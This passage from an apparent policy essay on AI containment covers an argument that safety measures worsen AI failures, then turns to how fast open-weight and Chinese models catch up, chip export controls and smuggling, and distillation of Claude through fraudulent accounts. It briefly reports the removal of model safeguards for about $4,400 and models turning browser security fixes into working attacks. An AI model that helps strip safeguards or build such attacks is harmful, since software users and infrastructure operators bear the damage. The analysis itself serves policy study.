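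Applied to AI, the argument has four premises. An AI system will at some point fail disastrously, which the three philosophers define as directly causing at least 10,000 deaths. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things are likely to be. Safety measures increase how powerful AI is likely to be at that first failure. And people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse. It follows that people shouldn't make AI safer. The argument doesn't apply to most everyday safety measures. Sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't lead to more dangerous scalpels.

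Cappelen and colleagues consider the optimistic reply that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. They answer that safety depends on fallible regulators and programmers, and that near-perfect safety requires precision that destruction does not. They argue that using AI to improve safety wouldn't remove the problem, because the balance between protection and harm would fluctuate, and one bad period with a very powerful system could be disastrous.

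Another reply is to limit the damage from failures instead of preventing them. Ordinary measures of this kind can be worthwhile, such as developing an antiviral drug against a known threat. But repairing damage is generally harder than causing it, and some damage is permanent. Limiting the damage may also postpone some failures until AI is more powerful.

The third reply is that people might learn from the first disaster, or that the benefits of AI might outweigh it. The paper answers that if safety measures make one disaster worse, they make every disaster worse. It concedes that the matter is complicated if a catastrophe is coming anyway, because preventing smaller disasters along the way would still save lives.

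The argument has two serious weaknesses. One is that its first premise assumes failure is certain, when safety measures might make it less likely. A measure that cuts the chance of a disaster from 50 to 20 per cent, but doubles the damage if one occurs, still reduces the expected damage by a fifth.

The answer about repeated climbs is also weak. A climber who falls has to start again from the ground, but AI doesn't become less powerful when one system fails. Suppose the damage from a failure doubles every year, and without safety measures failures would occur in years three to six, causing 8, 16, 32 and 64 units of damage. Measures that prevented all but the last would make the first failure eight times worse but cut the total damage from 120 units to 64. Failing early is better only if it persuades people to stop or change course. But Cappelen and colleagues think it "somewhat naive" to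 expect even a severe failure to end all climbing, and a mild one would presumably be less persuasive.

In this argument, the damage from an AI failure depends on how powerful AI is at the time, whatever the date. A halt that works would keep that damage from growing by stopping AI from becoming more powerful, and Cappelen and colleagues list bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware among the policies that might follow from their conclusion. Partial containment could make the eventual failure worse if it prevents small disasters with existing models while leading companies go on building stronger ones. It would save lives in the meantime, but it could also remove the accidents that might have alarmed people into acting.

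They leave open one case in which helping the climber could be a good idea. Handles fixed to the rock would let her climb higher, but she could also grab them as she fell, so a fall from a greater height might hurt her less. Stronger hospital networks and better disease monitoring work the same way. They may make governments more relaxed about powerful AI, but they also reduce the damage when something goes wrong, at least if the cause is a criminal with a stolen model and not a superintelligence.

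## Measurements of how fast AI capabilities spread

How long a restriction can delay the spread of AI capabilities depends on how quickly other developers catch up with the leaders and how quickly the price of a given ability falls. Researchers have measured both. On most measures, the best open-weight models are three to seven months behind the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private and sell access. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

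### How to calculate a lag

Researchers measure how far a model lags behind the leaders by comparing scores on the same benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. The lag is the time between a leading model first reaching a score and the later model matching it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51 on the index. OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.4 had reached that score 3.4 months earlier.

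Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which no model was clearly better. The average lag between the two dates was four months. The lag depends on what counts as "clearly better", because the scores are uncertain. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and treated an open model as level with an older leading model if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model's main score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

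Companies release models every few weeks or months, so a follower's score usually falls between those of two earlier models. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, has an ECI of 151.6, which is between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Its lag is more than eight months if measured from GPT-5 and five months if measured from Gemini 3 Pro. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 discusses this problem and prefers to compare smooth lines fitted to the scores. A straight line between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro would put Kimi K2.6 a little under seven months behind.

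Epoch also reports an average gap of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The best open models matched what the leading models could do about four months earlier, under a generous rule for ties, but OpenAI had taken about twice that long to improve by about 8 points.

### The figures for 2026

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July, tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks. The short tasks ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need deep expertise. One of the networks required a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which the institute thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released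 four months earlier. On the long attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. The ability to sustain an attack may therefore spread more slowly than the individual skills, though the institute had few networks to test on and treats the network result as weaker evidence.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was released six months before GLM-5.2, and again close to Opus 4.6 in hacking ability. CAISI had earlier used nine benchmarks in five fields to estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro, from another Chinese company, was about eight months behind the leading American models.

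Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, has figures from the autumn for particular skills. In one test, models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months.

| Comparison | Source | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed, general ability | Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | 4 (6 on the stricter rule) |
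| Open-weight and closed, Artificial Analysis index | yaroslavvb, June 2026 | 3.4 |
| Open-weight and closed, hacking | UK AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Open-weight and closed, hacking | Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| Open-weight and closed, furniture assembly | Epoch AI, September 2026 | about 7 |
| Chinese and American, general ability | Epoch AI, since 2023 | 7 on average (from 4 to 14) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | CAISI, May 2026 | about 8 |
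| GLM-5.2 and American models | CAISI, July 2026 | 6 overall, 4 in hacking |

The rows overlap because the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, and they show no clear trend. Epoch's general lag grew slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four in 2026. The British institute's lag for hacking was between six and ten months through most of 2025, then shrank. Epoch's longer figure for hacking in October comes from a different set of tests, so it doesn't show that the gap widened again. In September, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, in Tom's Hardware, covered a Mozilla report with a figure close to Epoch's. Two months later, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown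 on distillation. If that happens, it would suggest that governments can influence the lag.

### Where the figures mislead

Developers can tune a model to do well on well-known benchmarks without making it much better at anything else. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds open models four to six months behind on the public ones, but eight to ten months behind on those with secret questions. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. Its developer, Z.ai, had placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language. GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent on PortBench and GPT-5.5 scored 78, but on a public programming benchmark they scored 75 and 81. PortBench may also be harder, which could explain part of the difference.

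Easy tests also hide gaps. In CAISI's results for one set of mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100, so the test cannot show how much better a stronger model is. This is one reason to be careful with percentages such as the 2.7 per cent gap between the top American and Chinese models in Stanford University's AI Index, reported in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). A difference in score that small can still mean many months of work.

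Leading companies also keep some of their best models to themselves. Epoch can score only models with enough public results, so it warns that the true gap may be larger than its estimate. But a hidden lead gives defenders extra time only if defenders know about it. If a company discovers a dangerous ability in January and tells nobody until June, a hospital loses five months it could have used to prepare.

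Other errors make the lag look longer than it is. *Position*, by Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how people can improve a finished model by giving it better tools or more computing power while it works. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The leaders can do the same with their own models, so this may not narrow their lead. But a criminal who needs one particular ability can still benefit, even if the leaders have moved on. The British institute didn't try to get the most out of the open models it tested, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

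CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do as well as by how far behind they are. That seems right for misuse. If last winter's best model could help someone attack a power grid, a Chinese system that matches it could too, even if this summer's best model is better.

### From the data centre to a gaming card

Not everyone can immediately run an open-weight model on their own computer. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips, which most people would have to rent from a cloud company. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a gaming computer's graphics card catch up with frontier performance within a year or less. That is faster than the couple of years Toner had suggested, but the finding is more than a year old and the lag may have changed.

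These lags suggest a rough sequence. At first, only the developer has the capability, and it can monitor and ban its customers. After perhaps four to seven months, anyone who can rent enough chips can use an open model with the safeguards removed, though a cloud company might still notice. After about a year, a model with the same capability may run on a home computer, without involving either company.

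The first stage is the most useful part of Toner's adaptation buffer, and four to seven months is shorter than the year or two she assumed. That leaves defenders little time to test and install new software across a hospital network. In October, Epoch reported that Z.ai's newer open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could exploit an even shorter delay, between when the makers of the Firefox browser publish the code for a security fix and when the update reaches users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

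### Falling prices and the delay a control could buy

In the delay formula, ln *k* / ln *r*, *r* is the factor by which the price falls each year. If measurements show the price falling by a factor of *f* over *m* months, a control that multiplies the price by *k* causes a delay of *m* × ln *k* / ln *f* months.

The British institute has the most direct measurements of *f*. It took hacking tasks that an older closed model and a newer open one both solved every time, and compared the cost per task at advertised prices. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, while GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. The gap was much larger for the other pair, with Opus 4.5 at $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months later, at $0.28. These are prices for running a model, and they may have fallen partly because of thinner profit margins rather than better technology, but they are what an attacker pays.

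Training costs are harder to measure. Epoch estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Mixtral 8x22B, which the French company Mistral released 13 months later, took about a ninth as many and has almost the same ECI as the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The comparison is rough because Epoch calls the Mixtral estimate speculative and the original GPT-4 scored about four points higher. It also leaves out any fall in the price of computing. The table adds the older estimate for GPT-3.

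| Measured fall in cost | Delay if a control doubles the cost | Delay if a control raises the cost tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Training to GPT-3's level: 10-fold in 24 months | 7 months | 24 months |
| Training compute for GPT-4's level: 9-fold in 13 months | 4 months | 14 months |
| Hacking tasks, Opus 4.6 to GLM-5.2: 2.5-fold in 4 months | 3 months | 10 months |
| Hacking tasks, Opus 4.5 to DeepSeek V4 Pro: 45-fold in 5 months | less than 1 month | 3 months |

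A control that doubles the cost of a fixed ability delays its spread by a few months, and one that raises the cost tenfold delays it by between about three months and two years. The shorter delays come from the 2026 prices for running models, which matter more once somebody has published the weights. A control would have to multiply the price by about 15 to delay the spread by a year at the rate in the third row.

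The last row is better read as a one-off drop than as a steady rate, since a 45-fold fall every five months would compound to about 9,000-fold in a year. It still illustrates how a price control can fail. If a government somehow made DeepSeek V4 Pro ten times as expensive, it would cost $2.80 per task, less than a quarter of the price of Opus 4.5 five months earlier. A tenfold increase would also raise the cost of a Firefox attack to about $10,000, which might deter a teenager but not a gang that expected to steal a million dollars.

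These calculations apply to controls that raise costs. A company that delays releasing its weights by a year may delay copying by more than any of these figures, unless someone else publishes an equal model first, as several Chinese companies probably would at present.

### Chinese models in American companies

Open-weight models have spread widely through American business. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) reported, after a seven-month investigation, that companies choose Chinese models because the models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American systems.

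Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes how the three companies in the investigation use Chinese models. Airbnb uses customised versions of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, to handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. DoorDash, a food delivery company, had made more than trivial use of 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere built the main model in its coding tool, Cursor, on one from Moonshot AI, which the public learned only when an independent developer worked it out. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of the past year's downloads from the leading site for sharing open models. Other developers also build on them. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises Congress on China, counts more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen.

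The chairmen compare this with the spread of telephone equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American networks bought it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. According to Smalley's (2026) summary in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the chairmen warn that removing the models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

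The evidence for "years" is thin. The years and billions in the chairmen's foreword refer to equipment such as Huawei's, though the chairmen think AI is beginning to follow the same pattern. For AI models, they write that replacement "can take months of work". DoorDash told them that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses almost immediately. Their stronger point is that people can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. A company may therefore not know it has the model, and finding all the copies could well take longer than replacing them.

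Removing Chinese models from American companies would solve only part of the containment problem. The chairmen want to bar these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, which could reduce the government's dependence on them and close off some routes for spying, but everyone else would still have access to the weights. The chairmen cite public reports that someone who broke into several of South Korea's largest banks in the autumn used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. They also say that stripping most of the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model costs about $4,400.

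They go further and argue that it is no longer safe to assume a six-month lag in cybersecurity. Their main evidence is an American developer's September report that Z.ai's newest model, GLM-5.3, could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release five months earlier. The developer competes with Z.ai and has an interest in how Congress sees it. On Epoch's broader hacking index, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. Still, the two estimates differ by only a month or two, and either leaves defenders little time.

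### Copying an ability and reaching it first

The frontier has not spread in the same way. Epoch AI finds that every model to take the lead on its index since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies, which build most of the data centres needed for frontier models, have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4 came out. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, counts only four substantial providers of closed models.

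Epoch's estimates show that training a leading model now takes much more compute than it used to, while surpassing an older model takes much less than the older model did. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, may have taken 24 times as much compute as GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3.2, released that December, took about a fifth as much as GPT-4, yet scored at least 20 points higher than GPT-4 and nearly caught up with Grok 4. A rule covering only the largest training runs would have applied to Grok 4 but not to DeepSeek-V3.2.

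The small number of frontier developers strengthens the case for a short pause, but that case also has to account for the Chinese companies close behind them. If only American developers paused and everyone else kept up the same pace, an average lead of seven months would be gone in seven months. With a four-month lead, the smallest Epoch has recorded, a six-month pause would put a Chinese developer ahead.

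That calculation assumes followers could keep up their pace with less to copy, which may not be true. The American government has accused six leading Chinese developers of using distillation on an industrial scale. Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, significantly below the newest frontier models, though above GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 failed the hardest levels of a test of building cyberattacks, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, may pass on common skills better than the rarest ones. But if the report about Z.ai's model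 is right, another Chinese company had closed much of that gap by September.

Nobody has measured how fast the followers would move if the leaders stopped, because the leaders have never stopped for long enough. A seven-month lead would last 14 months if the followers then slowed to half their present pace, but only about seven if they have mostly been relying on their own research.

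## The enforcement record of chip export controls and limits on model access

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since 2022, and these controls are the largest test so far of partial containment. They are meant to keep Chinese developers behind by limiting their computing power, but they don't forbid anyone in China to build advanced AI. Some American AI companies also refuse to sell access to their models in China. Some chips and model access still reach China despite these restrictions, and people disagree about how much the restrictions have achieved.

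### Four years of changing rules

Before 2022, American export rules covered particular Chinese companies, such as Huawei, and some chipmaking machines. In October 2022, the Commerce Department extended them to every chip above a performance threshold.

| Date | Change | Step of AI development it mainly affected |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Commerce requires licences to send the most powerful AI chips to China | Training frontier models in China |
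| October 2023 | Commerce tightens the limits and applies them to more chips | Training on slower chips that had escaped the first rule |
| December 2024 | Commerce restricts high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | Making AI chips in China |
| April 2025 | Commerce requires licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to stay under the limits | Running models, which suits the H20 better than training |
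| July 2025 | The government lets H20 sales resume | Running models (loosened) |
| January 2026 | Commerce begins to consider licences for the stronger H200 case by case | Training and running models (loosened) |
| November 2026 | Commerce restricts chips for overseas data centres that Chinese companies could rent | Training on chips outside China |

The early rules left a large legal trade in place. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites estimates that roughly a million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, most of them versions Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the limits. When the US government stopped H20 sales in April 2025, China had already imported almost $18 billion worth. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes how the US government quietly reversed that decision three months later. The Chinese government then restricted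 H20 imports.

President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if 25 per cent of the proceeds went to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The rule that followed in January ended the almost automatic refusal of applications. Applicants had to show that the sales would not leave American customers short of chips, that the buyers had screening procedures, and that the chips had been independently tested in the United States.

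The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) showed that Commerce had used this power to approve the sale of more than 879,000 of the 3.4 million AI chips that companies had asked to sell to China. The buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. But the records date from May and describe the chips as "Approved, not shipped", and Nvidia later said it had stopped sending the H200 to China, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 had arrived by November.

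The infeasibility argument usually blames defectors for the failure of containment. Those approvals matter to it because a government can undo its own restriction faster than smugglers can. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as Nvidia's older H100. If every approved chip had shipped, six months of American licences would have given China more computing power than smugglers had probably delivered by the end of 2025.

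The November 2026 rule closed what TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* calls a simple gap, which let Chinese companies rent time abroad on advanced chips they couldn't legally buy. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule covers data centres in more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a higher risk of diversion. Exporters and data centres must check who owns or controls their customers. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get a licence, so much of the rule's effect will come in 2027.

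### Smuggled chips

In October 2023, CNAS expected that Chinese buyers could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried. It hoped enforcement could hold the number to tens or hundreds, fewer than a single AI laboratory would need. CNAS later estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. At those levels, smuggled chips would have supplied between 1 and 40 per cent of the computing power for training that China acquired that year, with a median of 10 per cent.

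Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of chip smuggling. Its central estimate is that chips with the combined computing power of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power, but only 3 per cent of the world's.

Epoch estimated this figure in two ways. The first starts with chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legitimate supply chains, about 282,000 H100-equivalents in total. Epoch lowers that total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raises the result to account for undetected cases. The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China, where selling the chips is legal, by the number of chips each sells. The methods give medians of about 530,000 and 700,000, respectively.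 Their agreement is reassuring but not decisive, because both ranges are very wide.

Estimating total smuggling from known cases requires a guess about what share is detected. Epoch's median is 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%. It based these figures partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble chip smuggling.

Four cases show the range of sizes and how far each has got in the courts:

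| Case | Alleged diversion | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro, an American server maker | $2.5 billion of servers, with about 80,000 chips | American prosecutors have charged several people, including a co-founder |
| Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company | About 50,000 chips, worth roughly $1.7 billion | Under investigation; the company denies smuggling |
| Aperia, a Singaporean cloud company | $250 million, about 10,000 chips | The chief executive has pleaded not guilty |
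| Hao Global | 1,776 chips | Plea deal |

Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch's list of alleged diversions, and neither case is resolved. The Supermicro indictment explicitly states that $510 million worth of the servers reached China, and only suggests that most of the servers did. The Megaspeed figure comes from a late-2025 audit in which Nvidia could find only 86,000 of the at least 136,000 chips Megaspeed had imported. Nvidia has since said that it visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of them. Without Megaspeed, the alleged total would fall from 282,000 to 171,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's range already allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China.

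Other evidence points the opposite way. Grunewald cites a report in The Information that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, according to two people who know her. Some of these shipments may overlap with the cases above. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records, which don't depend on informants, and notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Honest errors could explain part of the difference, but it is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling.

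Enforcement has relied heavily on companies checking their own customers. According to Fortune (2026), corporate compliance programmes were meant to be a cure-all but have caught only some of the diversion. In the Megaspeed case the auditor was Nvidia, which profits from selling the chips. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Grunewald finds that in most of the alleged cases a little-known company ordered far more chips than it had a clear use for, and still received them. The servers in the Supermicro case would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Thailand, which has only a few hundred megawatts in total. An inspector who asked where the buyer planned to install them might have stopped the sale.

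### Rented chips

Chinese companies have also gained access to advanced chips without smuggling, by renting them in other countries. Until the November rule, this was generally legal under American law as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company had its headquarters in China. Megaspeed did most of its known business by renting out chips this way, and Alibaba was among its customers.

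Nobody knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that they could have been using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total from all sources, including rented chips, at 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The upper rental figure is more than three times that 2.8 million. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

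If that is right, the chip rules missed a great deal. But rented and smuggled chips pose regulators different problems. The law did not cover renting, so the scale of renting is weak evidence of whether officials can enforce a rule against it. Rented chips also stay outside China, where an American rule can still cut off the customer, while a smuggled chip is beyond regulators' reach for as long as it works.

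### What the controls have left China with

Estimates of China's share of world AI computing power range from about 5 to about 12 per cent, partly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* finds that, excluding smuggled chips, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025 and that their share was falling. Epoch's customs data suggest that about 10 per cent of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips, compared with 72 per cent in the United States. ChinaTalk's estimate, which also counts computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, is about 12 per cent.

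The difference between individual sites is just as large. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the largest American one.

China has responded by making more chips. Huawei produced about 800,000 AI chips in 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million in 2026. But Huawei's best chip has roughly half the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Huawei's expected output for 2026 amounts to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million.

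Memory is the tightest constraint on Huawei's chip output. About half of its 2026 chips use a slower kind of memory that China can make in quantity. Another 430,000 depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers supplied. Chinese factories can make enough high-bandwidth memory for only about 240,000 chips. Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if smuggling brought Huawei ten times as much usable memory as Chinese factories supplied in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

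This is better evidence for the controls than China's overall share is. Huawei has unfilled orders and a government that wants it to succeed, but it can't freely buy the memory or the best chip-making machines. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* treats Huawei's weakness as a reason to keep the controls. Opponents reply that the controls have given Huawei a protected home market, which will pay for better chips later. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reports that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion in a year. But Beijing has discouraged purchases of American chips, so Huawei would probably have gained some of that market even without the controls.

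Chinese developers describe a shortage of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a problem for the company and that money never had been. Moonshot AI usually leaves about six months between major models. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the company expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing power overseas. With 12 months between releases and the same improvement in each, Moonshot would progress at half its old pace, and a seven-month lag behind the leaders would grow to 13 months within a year.

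Companies may exaggerate a chip shortage to win subsidies or explain a late product. But Moonshot also has reasons to play one down, since investors and customers might leave a company that is running out of chips. Grunewald cites Chinese financing filings which indicate that Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which bought them through a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. If the filings are accurate, a leading developer was short enough of chips to turn to unusual suppliers, and the controls did not stop it from getting access to banned servers.

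### Would the gap have been smaller without the controls?

Critics of the controls cite the seven-month average lag of Chinese models as evidence of failure, because the gap has not grown over four years of restrictions. Supporters reply that there might be no gap without the restrictions. The lag is consistent with both views, so it is not enough to show whether the controls have worked.

One difficulty is timing, because a chip rule doesn't affect chips already in the country. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* describes how High-Flyer, the investment fund behind DeepSeek, increased its stock from 100 chips in 2015 to 1,000 in 2019 and then paid for two data centres. At one point only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, had as many chips. DeepSeek's early success is therefore little evidence about the effect of later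 rules. The same rules should matter more as old chips wear out and frontier AI development requires more chips.

Revenue also affects how many chips a company can buy. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together from AI. With so much less revenue, the Chinese firms would probably have bought fewer chips even without export controls, so the controls can't account for the whole difference in computing power.

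Rough arithmetic suggests that computing power doesn't fully explain the lag either. The United States has received about seven times as much computing power as China since 2022. If effective computing power grows fourfold each year, as in the earlier example of a computing overhang, a sevenfold difference equals about 17 months of growth. The measured lag is less than half of that. National totals are a crude guide to single models, because American companies split their chips among many projects and use a large share of them to serve customers. Still, the shorter lag could mean that Chinese developers have made up ground through better algorithms or by copying American models.

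Prices on China's grey market also hint at how long the controls delay developers. Epoch found that smuggled chips could sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. With training costs falling threefold each year, the delay formula gives a delay of four to eight months for that markup if chips are the whole cost of training, and two to five months if they are half of it. That is modest, but of the same order as the lag itself. The calculation leaves out the difficulty of buying in bulk. One dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and a developer that needs 100,000 chips in one building can't easily assemble them from orders that small.

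The November rule could provide much better evidence, because it will hurt Chinese developers that depended on rented chips abroad more than those that own chips at home. If the first group fell behind the second after the rule took effect, that would show the controls had a measurable effect, while critics would have a stronger case if both groups kept their pace. To compare the groups, researchers would need figures that companies now keep private, including how much computing power went into each model and where the chips were.

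It would also have to allow for American companies' clampdown on the copying of their models, which The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports came at the same time as the tighter limits on chips. Either measure could cause a slowdown in 2027, and researchers could separate their effects only by finding developers that lost one kind of access and kept the other.

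### Copying models through their answers

Distillation is a normal way for companies to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own systems. The dispute is about developers who use it on a competitor's model without permission.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. The company found about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. All three campaigns targeted Claude's strongest skills, such as writing software and using other programs to complete long tasks.

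The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much each company gained. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 per cent of the total, but Anthropic says it had Claude grade answers and write out reasoning step by step. A few hundred thousand good examples can be valuable in the later rounds of training, which use much less data than the first. Followers can also react quickly to new releases. MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

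Anthropic argues that outsiders have misread China's AI progress as proof that chip controls don't work, when much of that progress depended on abilities taken from American models. It adds that copying on this scale requires advanced chips, so the controls limit copying too. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, because it competes with the Chinese companies and has long supported export controls. Its evidence shows that the copying happened, but not how much it improved the Chinese models. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers.

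Reuters found signs that the practice extends well beyond three companies. It reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, which describe increasingly sophisticated ways to train on American models' output (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). The version in Deccan Chronicle, *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), adds that this could undercut the chip controls. That seems right for a developer trying to match an existing model, because distillation reduces the computing power it needs. Distillation is less useful to a developer trying to take the lead, since there is no stronger model to copy.

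In February Anthropic said it had built tools to detect copying, shared warning signs with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, and made it harder to open the types of account that copiers had abused most. These included accounts for education, security research and new companies, so honest users in these groups also find it harder to open them. The measures did not stop the copying. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that in October Anthropic again described copying on an industrial scale and added further safeguards, including limits on how users can alter the record of a conversation. The federal government moved more slowly. It had publicly accused Chinese developers, but by mid-October it had not put any of them on its trade blacklist over distillation and had no comprehensive policy on the practice.

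### Stolen weights

Companies can protect a dangerous model from distillation by keeping it private, because outsiders can't query it. Theft of the weights is then one of the few remaining ways to get the model, and it would capture even the rare skills that distillation may transfer poorly.

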